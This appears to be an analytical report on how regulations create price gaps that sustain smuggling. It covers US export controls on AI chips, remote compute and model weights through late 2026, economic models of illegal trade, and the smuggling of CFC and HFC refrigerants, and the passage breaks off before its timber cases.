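# Price Gaps and Illegal Trade: From Refrigerants, Timber and Wildlife to AI Chips and Model Weights

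## What AI chips and model weights are restricted, and by whom?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese buyers still obtain them through smugglers and middlemen, or use them by renting machines in other countries. A related trade has developed in AI models and in accounts for using them. Studies of environmental crime, covering goods such as refrigerants, timber and wildlife, suggest that when regulation makes a product much more expensive or unobtainable on one side of a border, the price difference sustains smuggling by making it profitable. The question is whether this also explains the continuing trade in restricted chips, computing power and models.

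A price gap here is the difference between what a product costs where buyers can get it legally and what it costs where a rule restricts it. To identify which rule created a gap, we need to know what each government forbids, and to whom. For AI, these rules have changed almost every year since 2022, and they differ for chips, rented computing and models.

### Chips, servers and models

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia, an American company, designs the main chips in this trade, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to a generation called Hopper, and the newer B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell. Buyers rarely want a single chip, so the chips are commonly sold in servers of eight, wired together to share one job. A large training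 run connects many such servers. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute", whether a developer owns the chips or rents them.

Developers want the newest chips because each generation is much more powerful. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together would have had 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s. One B200 has roughly 2.3 times the performance of one H200, so a developer without B200s can match them with H200s but has to buy, power and connect more than twice as many chips. The H200 is still worth having because Chinese alternatives have yet to match some of its capabilities and it is especially useful for training in combination with Nvidia's software, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

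Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware, and copying it costs next to nothing. Some developers, such as DeepSeek in China, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights of their closed models on their own servers and sell only access, through an app or a paid connection for programmers.

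### US chip rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first of the current chip rules on 7 October 2022 and reinforced them on 17 October 2023. The stated aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips of military importance. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich said that the controls started at the level of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, that officials adjusted them in 2023, and that in late 2024 they added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

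The rules restrict chips above a performance threshold. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A company needs a licence to send a chip above the threshold to China, and for most of this period officials reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that refusal was the default. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, and after the 2023 rules it sold the H20 there.

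In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 as well, and for a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Tom's Hardware calls this a ban, and for a time it had that effect. By July 2025 the administration had agreed to let licensed sales resume. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, observed that Chinese demand for the B200, H100 and H200 stayed strong after the easing, which is consistent with the H20 being a poor substitute for them.

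A larger concession followed. On 8 December 2025 Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and on 13 January 2026 the office put this into a rule, which it presented in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Blackwell chips remained out of reach. The conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out, are heavy:

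- Exports must not delay any order from a customer in the United States.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the testing condition sends chips bound for China through the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026). Regulation therefore added a cost even to legal H200s. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had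 stopped shipping these products, and gave no reason.

For a year, it was unclear whether the restrictions covered Chinese companies operating outside China. Quartz (2026) reported new Commerce Department guidance that the 2023 licence requirement covers chips for Chinese-headquartered firms and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. A spokesperson described this as a clarification of existing rules. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead reports that the department created a gap in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce a broader rule on worldwide chip exports, and that nobody knows how many chips were exported through it. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. Anyone counting "smuggled" chips has to decide whether to include these purchases, because a Chinese subsidiary's purchase of a Blackwell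 server in Malaysia during that year either breached the 2023 requirement or went through a gap in it.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Remote access means renting time on chips in a data centre in another country, so the chips never cross the restricted border. US export law barely restricted this until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026) traces the gap to opinions from 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department held that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A Chinese developer that could not legally import a B200 could legally rent one in Malaysia, so it had an alternative to smuggling. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this route, but the administration acted before the bill became law.

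The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and gives the purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the department's vocabulary, hence the title.)

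Under its first part, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, labelled D:5 in the regulations, include China, Russia and Iran. "Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP. An H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. For the more powerful B200, it is only about 330 chips. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so the threshold is also about 760 H100-equivalents, a unit analysts often use for compute. A university group or a small company could rent less than this, but a developer training a leading model would need more.

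Splitting a rental between sites does not necessarily keep it under the threshold. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as one. An operator that bought its chips for permitted customers also needs a licence when it later starts serving Chinese ones. Officials will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

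The rule requires a licence for the export, re-export or transfer of the chips, depending on what the exporter knows about their use. It does not treat remote access itself as an export, although news accounts tend to describe it that way. A data centre that already served such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An operator abroad therefore mainly risks losing access to future chips, which is serious for a growing business but less so for one that has all it needs. The legal status of past rentals also remains unsettled, as Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about them contestable.

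The second part requires exporters to get a licence to ship any advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The official reason is a high risk of diversion, which means sending goods bought through a legitimate channel to a buyer or country they were not licensed for. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion.

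Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, illustrates why the administration dealt with rental and diversion together. It provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating it on suspicion of also diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Before the rule, renting out the computing power was lawful in principle and diverting the chips was not, though both could start with the same purchase of servers.

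The rule's deadlines affect how prices and shipment figures from this period should be read. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, shipments already in transit on 19 November may arrive until 21 December 2026, and existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the customers concerned. By early December, the firm had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled. The threshold could still change, because this is an interim final rule, in force while the department takes public comments until 19 January 2027.

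### Model weights

The US government has tried only once to license the export of model weights as such. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also added an entry, 4E091, to the export-control list for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The entry did not cover weights that a developer had already published for anyone to download. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed 4E091 from the list. The government officially stated then that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

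American export law no longer has a classification specific to model weights. General prohibitions, such as the ban on supplying a foreign weapons programme, can still apply to them. But for an ordinary buyer or downloader, the restrictions come from the owner's rights under copyright and trade-secret law, and from the terms on which a developer releases or withholds a model. "Unlicensed" therefore means different things for chips and weights. An unlicensed chip has moved without a government licence that the law required, while unlicensed weights are held or used without the owner's permission, because they leaked or because the user broke the conditions of an open-weight release.

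Access to closed models is similar. According to Wiley Rein, the Commerce Department has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided that they cannot download it and receive no controlled technology. By that reasoning, a person in China who sends questions to a closed model in the United States does not import anything. If the developer refuses customers in China, a middleman who sells them access anyway breaks the developer's terms of service, and perhaps other laws, but not necessarily an export control. Who makes the rule matters for the comparison with smuggling, because a company can close accounts and sue but cannot search cargo or prosecute a reseller.

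### The position inside China

Chips that left the United States or Malaysia illegally can still be legal to sell in China. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, that according to lawyers anyone in China may receive and sell US-restricted Nvidia chips if they have paid the border tariffs. The people who send the chips there violate American rules. This trade is a grey market, meaning that the goods reached the seller in breach of a law or contract but may be legal to sell. Sellers can therefore trade fairly openly, whereas sellers of contraband ordinarily have to hide from the police.

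The lawyers' account probably needs qualifying now, because Beijing has since tightened its own control of imports. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic processors. In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. For the H200, they went further and required approval for imports. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first deliveries reached the mainland only in August 2026, under case-by-case licences for ByteDance and Tencent. The United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which Beijing required the company to keep outside the mainland. A trader who brings in an H200 without Chinese approval may well break Chinese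 rules too, even if China does not penalise breaches of the American restriction.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each. The Information had reported earlier that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. If each of the ten approved buyers had an allowance of 100,000, Washington had been willing to license up to a million, at least five times as many. US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing, rather than Washington, is keeping the stockpile off the mainland. According to the same report, small quantities of H200s have nevertheless reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing's restrictions were therefore partly responsible for any premium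 that mainland buyers paid for an H200 in the autumn of 2026, whereas Blackwell chips are scarce mainly because Washington has never cleared them for sale to China.

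## How does a regulation create a price gap that pays for smuggling?

Restrictions make advanced chips scarce in mainland China, which raises their price. Smuggling is profitable only if that price covers the cost of buying the chips, moving them, bribing people along the way and losing the shipments that customs officers find. Economists have studied this calculation for decades, mainly in work on tariffs and illegal drugs.

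### What makes illegal trade profitable

Chapter 2 of *Illegal Trade in Environmentally Sensitive Goods* (2012) identifies four drivers of the illegal trade in wildlife, timber, fish, hazardous waste and ozone-depleting chemicals: cost differences between legal and illegal products, demand, conditions that make the law easy to break, and weak enforcement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares government policies, published the report, and Chatham House, a London think tank, supplied most of the research.

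Some illegal products are cheaper because the supplier avoids the cost of obeying the law. A waste company that follows the rules must pay for proper treatment, and the OECD cites a 2009 estimate that incinerating waste in the Netherlands cost four times as much as shipping it to China. In other markets, the law allows some of the product, but less than people want to buy. The price then rises, as it has for caviar, and anyone with an illegal source can sell at the higher price. The law bans all trade in many endangered animals and plants, so they have no legal supply. In autumn 2026, mainland China had a small legal supply of H200s and no legal supply of Blackwell chips.

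These situations put different limits on what a smuggler can charge. If buyers can get as much of the legal product as they want, nobody will pay more than the legal price for contraband, so the most a smuggler can gain by avoiding compliance is what compliance would have cost. A quota raises the price of legal units too, and smuggled ones can sell for nearly as much if buyers cannot tell the difference or do not care. Under a complete ban there is no legal price to compete with, so only buyers' budgets and the available substitutes limit the price.

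### Cheaper than the legal product, dearer than abroad

Smuggled goods can sell for less than the legal price and still for much more than the world price. In 1995 the refrigerant CFC-12 cost $1–2 a pound on the world market, while American wholesalers charged $8–9, which included a heavy excise tax. A smuggler could sell it for about $8, according to *International Environmental Crime* (Hayman and Brack, 2002). The American buyer saved up to $1 a pound, and the smuggler received $6–7 more than the world price. The price gap is the full difference between the world price and the legal American price, and the buyer's discount is the part of it that the smuggler gives up to attract customers.

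Reports on illegal markets often give only one of these figures. Smuggled goods can sell at a discount only where there is a legal product to undercut, so the discount partly reflects taxes and compliance costs in that market. Where the law has removed the legal product, buyers may pay several times the foreign price for contraband because they have no other source. A finding that smuggled goods are cheap may therefore be consistent with a finding that they are expensive, because the two may compare them with different prices.

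### The break-even seizure rate

Let P be the price at which a smuggler sells one unit, c the cost of buying it, and t the cost of transport and bribes. Let p be the probability that the authorities seize the unit, and F the fine if they do. The smuggler spends c + t whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the unit arrives and earns P. With probability p the smuggler loses it and pays F as well. On average:

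expected profit = (1 − p)P − c − t − pF

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even seizure rate, which is the share of shipments a smuggler can lose before the trade stops paying:

break-even seizure rate = (P − c − t) / (P + F)

The top line is the profit on a unit that arrives. The bottom line is how much worse off a seizure leaves the smuggler, who loses the sale and pays the fine.

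In a hypothetical example, a unit costs 100 abroad and another 20 in transport and bribes, and it sells for 240. Each seized unit brings a fine of 60. If the authorities seize one unit in ten, the expected profit is 0.9 × 240 − 120 − 6, or 90 per unit. Smuggling stays profitable until the seizure rate reaches 120/300, or 40 per cent.

Doubling the fine to 120, equal to the whole profit on a successful delivery, lowers the break-even seizure rate only to 33 per cent. Doubling the sale price to 480, with the original fine, raises it to 67 per cent. At low seizure rates, fines therefore deter little unless they are large relative to the sale price, not just the profit. The OECD found that courts sometimes impose fines below the profit from the crime, and Hayman and Brack observed that offenders may treat such penalties as an operating cost.

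Each of the OECD's four drivers changes at least one term in this formula. Growing demand raises P. Differences between national rules can keep c low in one country while P is high in another. Corrupt officials reduce p, but bribing them adds to t. Enforcement agencies that give environmental crime less attention than drugs or weapons reduce p further, and light sentences reduce F.

The formula assumes that a smuggler cares only about the average result. But traders differ in how much risk they will accept, and someone who puts all their savings into a single crate may need a much larger margin than a firm that can spread its losses over hundreds. Ferrier (2008), in *Illicit Agricultural Trade*, includes these differences in a model of smuggling under a trade ban, in which the traders least worried about risk start first. Prison is harder to include, because F then has to stand for what a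 person would pay to avoid a sentence. The OECD acknowledges that researchers need to understand the role of risk better.

### Why a wider gap can accompany less smuggling

An expected profit of 90 per unit would not last if other people could enter the trade. They would bring in more units and compete for buyers until the price fell to the point where smugglers only just covered their costs. Setting expected profit to zero again, but this time solving for the price, gives:

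P = (c + t + pF) / (1 − p)

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) derive this formula for illegal drugs in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. Their t includes everything that makes an illegal business less efficient than a legal one, such as being unable to enforce a contract in court.

In the example, with a seizure rate of 10 per cent and a fine of 60, the price settles at 140. The gap over the foreign price is then 40 per unit sold, of which 20 pays for transport and bribes, about 13 for goods lost to seizure and about 7 for fines. If the authorities seize 40 per cent of shipments, the price has to rise to 240 for smuggling to remain worthwhile. The gap is then 140, of which 20 still pays for transport and bribes, 80 covers lost goods and 40 covers fines.

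The price gap is partly a result of enforcement, as well as a cause of smuggling. A rule opens the gap, the gap attracts smugglers, and their competition narrows it until it just covers their costs and risks. Better enforcement raises those costs, which widens the gap again, and buyers can then afford fewer units. If enforcement were perfect, nothing would get through and the gap would be at its widest.

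In Ferrier's model in *The Economics of Agricultural and Wildlife Smuggling*, a ban raises the price in the importing country and lowers it in the exporting country, where producers have lost their customers. The gap is larger when buyers and sellers respond little to price, or when few other countries can supply the product. Each smuggled unit narrows the gap, so, as Ferrier notes, reducing smuggling makes the remaining smuggling more profitable.

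Growing demand can also widen the gap, but unlike stronger enforcement, it increases the quantity smuggled. If all smugglers have the same costs and attitude to risk, they supply the extra units at an unchanged price. But if more cautious traders need a higher reward, as Ferrier assumes, the price has to rise to draw them in, which widens the gap. Telling whether demand has grown or enforcement has improved therefore requires knowing the quantity smuggled as well as the prices.

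If only a few smugglers have the necessary suppliers or customs contacts, they can keep the price above the break-even level and make a profit. Becker and colleagues allow for smugglers with unusually low costs, who earn extra profit even in a competitive market. These possibilities make the model hard to refute with price data. Researchers seldom know p or t, so they can explain almost any gap afterwards by assuming suitable risks, bribes or barriers to entry. To test the model, they need separate evidence on seizures, costs or quantities.

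Stories about rich smugglers are weak evidence of high average profits because they leave out the smugglers who lost their goods. In the example, a smuggler earns 20 on each unit that arrives when 10 per cent of units are seized, and 120 when 40 per cent are seized. The average profit, counting the seized units, is zero in both cases. Smugglers who get through earn more when enforcement is tougher because the price has to compensate all smugglers for the risk of seizure. Hayman and Brack note that the value of heroin can increase a hundredfold along the supply chain, while the profit rate is closer to 70 per cent after accounting for costs and the threat of penalties.

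The break-even price also determines whether smugglers can compete with a legal, taxed product. If the smugglers in the example need 140 and the taxed product costs 130, nobody will buy from them. If a higher tax raises the legal price to 160, they can attract customers at any price between 140 and 160. Becker and colleagues use this comparison to argue that a government can often reduce consumption more cheaply with a tax than with a ban. The government only has to make illegal supply more expensive than the taxed product, and it collects revenue from most sales instead of forcing suppliers to spend money on evasion.

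### How enforcement can increase spending on contraband

How much a higher price reduces purchases depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price changes by one per cent. Economists call demand inelastic when this figure, ignoring the minus sign, is below one. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent price rise cuts purchases by about 5 per cent. Total spending goes up by roughly 5 per cent because the price rises by a larger percentage than purchases fall.

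The table extends the example to a market where buyers purchase 1,000 units at the price of 140. The seizure rate changes, while the foreign price, transport costs and fine stay the same.

| Seizure rate | Price | Price gap | Units delivered, elasticity 0.5 | Buyers' spending, elasticity 0.5 | Units delivered, elasticity 1.5 | Buyers' spending, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 40 | 1,000 | 140,000 | 1,000 | 140,000 |
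| 25% | 180 | 80 | 882 | 159,000 | 686 | 123,000 |
| 40% | 240 | 140 | 764 | 183,000 | 446 | 107,000 |

With inelastic demand, raising the seizure rate from 10 to 40 per cent cuts deliveries by 24 per cent but increases buyers' spending by 31 per cent. Smugglers still break even on average, so the extra money goes to replacing seized goods, paying fines and running the trade. Becker and colleagues describe this as enforcement drawing resources into the illegal business. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same increase in seizures cuts deliveries by more than half and also reduces spending.

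In the inelastic case, a higher seizure rate leads smugglers to send more units even though fewer reach buyers. When one in ten is seized, smugglers have to send about 1,111 units to deliver 1,000. When four in ten are seized, they have to send about 1,273 to deliver 764. Seizures more than quadruple, from 111 to 509. A customs service that reports record seizures may therefore be succeeding even if smuggling attempts have increased. But seizures would also rise if demand grew, so seizure figures alone are not enough to tell whether enforcement is working.

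How much the extra spending matters depends on what the government wants. Becker and colleagues count the smugglers' costs as a loss to society, and conclude that with inelastic demand a ban is not worth enforcing unless consumption does more harm to others than it is worth to the user. A government that cares only about the number of units delivered would count only the one-quarter reduction shown in the table. Elasticities for illegal goods are also hard to estimate reliably because data on prices and quantities are scarce. Becker and colleagues report that most estimates for drugs are below one and centre on about one-half, but they vary widely.

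### Legal trade as cover

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling*, Bhagwati and Hansen (1973) started by assuming, as this section has so far, that a smuggler's costs don't depend on anybody else's trade. They tested the common belief that smuggling benefits a country because it gets around tariffs, which distort trade. They found that it often does not, and that the country is always worse off if legal imports continue alongside the smuggling. Suppose a product costs 100 abroad and the tariff is 50. As long as some traders import it legally, it sells for 150, so buyers gain nothing from the smuggled units. The government loses 50 on each of them, and smugglers spend some of that money on detours and concealment.

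This reasoning treats the tariff itself as the only harm. Ferrier points out that many modern restrictions exist to keep out pests or protect species, and that smuggling then causes damage the older models leave out. Without such damage, smuggling can leave a country better off. Metivier and Bouet, in *Is smuggling welfare-improving?*, estimated that traders smuggled between 4,668 and 10,232 tonnes of Mexican avocados a year into Costa Rica after it banned them, up to four times what local farmers grew. They calculated that the country was better off than if nobody had broken the ban.

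*A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia* (Pitt, 1979) describes a pattern in the Indonesian trade of the 1950s and 1960s that Bhagwati and Hansen's model could not explain. Traders smuggled rubber out of the country and also exported it legally, even though every legal shipment seemed to lose money, because they paid more for rubber at home than legal exports earned after tax.

Pitt's explanation was that the legal shipments hid the illegal ones. A firm that bought a lot of rubber and legally exported hardly any would attract attention. Much of the smuggling also took place in daylight at official ports. Traders there gave false weights, grades or invoices, sometimes with help from customs officers, and they needed genuine cargo to do so. Suppose a unit earns 70 through legal export and 90 through smuggling. A firm that ships equal amounts both ways earns 80 per unit on average,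 and competition forces it to pay growers about that much. It then loses about 10 on each legal unit and makes it back on each smuggled one.

From 1955 to 1964, the price of rubber in Indonesia averaged almost 37 per cent more than the return from legal export. For coffee, the difference was 40–45 per cent in 1960–61 and jumped to more than 200 per cent in 1962, when Indonesia accepted an international export quota and gave small farmers little of it. Without smuggling, coffee that could not be exported legally should have become cheap at home, so Pitt infers that smuggling surged, perhaps because officials had less reason to stop it. Once traders had filled the quota, enforcement could not turn any more illegal exports into taxed ones. The tighter limit on legal trade, combined with slack enforcement, probably both widened the gap and increased smuggling.

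Pitt had no direct count of smuggled goods. He estimated that 262,000 tonnes of rubber, or 41 per cent of the total trade, left Indonesia illegally in 1960, but this assumes that smuggling was equally difficult every year. The mechanism is still plausible well beyond Indonesia. The OECD expects illegal trade to grow alongside legal trade because there are more shipments to hide among. In the break-even formula, a large legal trade in the same or a similar product lowers p, and a complete ban removes that cover.

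### Missing imports in China

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, measured how strongly evasion responds to the amount of tax that can be avoided. They looked for hidden trade using mirror statistics: for 1,663 products in 1998, they compared the value that Hong Kong reported exporting to mainland China with the value that Chinese customs reported importing from Hong Kong. They then tested whether more value went missing for products with a higher combined tariff and value-added tax rate.

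A tax rate one percentage point higher went with a gap about 3 per cent larger between the two records. Since all the products crossed the same border in the same year, differences in national enforcement cannot explain the pattern. Other differences between products might explain it, so Fisman and Wei also compared changes from 1997 to 1998, when China cut many tariffs, and found a slightly smaller effect. Many importers had exemptions, and for fully exempt products a higher official tax rate had no effect on evasion, as one would expect if importers were responding to the tax they would actually have to pay.

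The totals are much less reliable than the relationship with tax. Chinese customs wrongly recorded some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong as coming from there, so on average China reported more imports than Hong Kong reported exports. Fisman and Wei argue that this error should not affect their main result, because the tax was the same wherever the goods came from. But it means that the sum of the differences does not measure smuggling.

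Most of the evasion seems to have involved false paperwork. More value went missing when a similar product had a lower tax rate, which suggests that importers were mislabelling goods. There was also some evidence that they understated prices, but Fisman and Wei found no sign that they hid the total quantity. In 1996, for example, the gap for the most heavily taxed types of furniture was 64 per cent higher than for the least taxed types. In 1997 China introduced uniform rates for furniture, and the difference shrank to about 3 per cent.

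Small tax increases raised evasion mainly when the rate was above the median of 34 per cent. Fisman and Wei suggest that evasion may involve a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only when the tax is high enough, or that the chance of detection stays the same while the reward grows. Both explanations fit the break-even condition, under which a price gap does not affect trade until it covers the cost of moving the goods and the risk of losing them.

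## What do refrigerants, timber and wildlife show about price gaps?

Refrigerants are the clearest test of the smuggling model. Governments restricted them on published dates, price records exist from before and after the restrictions, and smuggled gas is often chemically identical to legal gas. Timber and wildlife fit the model less well, because illegally cut logs may be legal to buy once they have crossed a border, and many wildlife products have no legal price to compare with.

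### CFCs in the United States

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were standard coolants in refrigerators and car air conditioners until scientists discovered that they destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, rich countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by January 1996, but developing countries had longer. Factories abroad therefore kept making cheap CFCs as the legal American supply shrank.

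Congress widened the price gap by taxing CFCs, starting at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and raising the rate every year after 1991. According to the OECD, the tax immediately doubled the price of the two most common CFCs, and by 1995 the taxed price was nearly three times the untaxed one. Hayman and Brack gave an American price of $8–9 a pound for that year. Applying the OECD's ratio to that price implies that the tax accounted for more than $5 of the roughly $7 gap between the American and world prices, and that the shrinking legal supply accounted for the rest.

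The authorities first detected illegal imports in 1992. By the mid-1990s CFCs were thought to be the second most valuable contraband passing through Miami, after cocaine. In 1994 an estimated 20–40 per cent of CFC-12 imports, or 9,000–18,000 tonnes, were illegal. An early clue was that prices quoted to retailers lagged behind the tax, which would be expected if untaxed gas was competing with taxed gas.

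The price per pound understates how much buyers stood to lose without CFCs. Car air conditioners built for CFCs usually could not run on the substitutes. Replacing the whole system typically cost $200–300 in 1995, and sometimes $800, while topping up the old one cost a few dollars a year. Most drivers would probably have paid well over $8 a pound to keep their air conditioning, so demand was inelastic. Demand was also high, because about 90 per cent of American cars had air conditioning, compared with about 10 per cent in the European Union.

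Smuggling was easy as well as profitable. Legal cargo from Europe to Latin America passed through Miami, so traders could declare CFCs as goods in transit and then sell them locally. The final buyers were thousands of small garages, too many for inspectors to visit individually.

In the ten years to 2001, American authorities seized 1,125 tonnes of CFCs, an estimated 11.5 per cent of what entered illegally. The break-even seizure rate was far higher. Ignoring transport and fines, a smuggler who bought at $2 a pound and sold at $8 would have broken even with 75 per cent of shipments seized. If transport and bribes had cost another $1 a pound and each seizure had brought a fine equal to the sale price, the break-even rate would still have been 31 per cent.

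The seizure estimate is hard to reconcile with the one for 1994, however. If 1,125 tonnes was 11.5 per cent of the total, smugglers brought in only about 9,800 tonnes in the whole decade, barely more than the lowest estimate for 1994 alone. Either the 1994 figure is much too high, or the authorities caught far less than 11.5 per cent. Smuggling was profitable in either case, but the discrepancy shows how little anyone knew about the quantities.

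The price gap predicts when and where the trade appeared. The trade grew in the United States as the tax rose and supply fell, declined as owners replaced their CFC equipment, and then emerged in developing countries when their restrictions began. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, an industry history from the European Fluorocarbons Technical Committee (EFCTC), gives estimates of up to 38,000 tons a year worldwide in the mid-1990s and up to 14,000 tonnes a year entering developing countries in 2006. The gap is less useful for predicting how much each country received, which also depended on the stock of old equipment, the trade routes and the inspectors.

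### The European quota on HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Regulators therefore count them in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, the weight of the gas multiplied by its global warming potential. For R-404A, a refrigerant common in supermarkets, this potential is 3,922, so one kilogram counts as almost four tonnes.

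Since 2015 the European Union has limited the total quantity of HFCs that companies may put on its market. It gives each producer and importer a quota and lowers the total in steps. The 2018 cut brought the total to 37 per cent below the starting level. Much of the evidence on what happened next comes from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, partly undercover.

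Traders expected the cut and built up stocks in 2017, and prices soared. EIA's *Doors wide open* (2019) contains figures from Öko-Recherche, which monitors prices for the European Commission. In the second quarter of 2018, refrigeration service companies paid more than nine times the 2014 price for R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant. R-404A peaked at almost 12 times its 2014 price early in 2018, then fell to a little over ten times. Öko-Recherche listed the stockpiles, more careful handling of the gas, a switch to other refrigerants, and illegal imports among the possible reasons for the fall.

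If contraband pushes prices down, prices should be lowest where contraband is most plentiful, and some evidence suggests they are. In September 2018, R-404A cost an average of €44.80 a kilogram in Greece and Cyprus and €140.09 in Denmark and Belgium, excluding the Danish tax. Greek companies reported large quantities of illegal gas arriving from Albania and Turkey. But these averages come from only five respondents to an EIA survey, and other differences between the markets may have contributed.

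### How much illegal HFC entered the EU?

EIA's main estimate is that the HFCs companies appear to have put on the market in 2018 exceeded the quota by 16.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

| Step | Million tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Bulk imports recorded by EU customs, 2018 | 119.42 |
| Minus recorded exports, 2018 | 48.47 |
| Plus production in the EU, at the 2017 level | 49.6 |
| Plus authorisations for gas inside imported equipment, at the 2017 level | 11.1 |
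| Minus exempt uses, such as medical inhalers | 14.2 |
| Estimated total on the market | 117.5 |
| Minus quota available in 2018 | 101.2 |
| Excess | 16.3 |

Companies declared the shipments in this table to customs, but customs officers had no way of checking whether the importer had any quota left. EIA calls this practice open smuggling. Gas that crossed the border in secret would be in addition to the 16.3 million tonnes.

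The weakest assumption is that European factories made as much in 2018 as in 2017. If they made a third less, the excess disappears. That is possible, since the available quota fell by about 40 per cent, although factories could also produce for export. Exempt uses matter less. Some companies told EIA that these might be as high as 17 million tonnes, which would still leave an excess of 13.5 million.

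Industry estimates for the same year are a little higher. Chemours, a refrigerant producer, claimed that about 22.5 million tonnes entered illegally. EFCTC (2020) reported that China's recorded exports to the EU in 2018 were 19 million tonnes, or 27 per cent, higher than the EU's recorded imports from China. EIA's *We expose illegal refrigerant trade in Europe* gives a later figure of as much as 30 million tonnes. Producers lose sales to smugglers, and EIA campaigns for tighter rules, so both have reasons to favour high figures. Still, their methods differ, and most of the estimates fall between about 15 and 30 per cent of the 2018 quota.

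The timing of the illegal imports fits the price gap less well than their total does. Honeywell, another producer, claimed that companies had illegally imported 10 million tonnes in 2015, two years before the price jump. EIA calculated that Chinese and European customs records differed by about 12.2 million tonnes in 2016 but only 4.3 million in 2017, when prices were rising sharply. One explanation is that the 2017 quota was still large, so importers could stockpile legally. Another is that differences in customs records measure smuggling poorly, as the timber cases below confirm.

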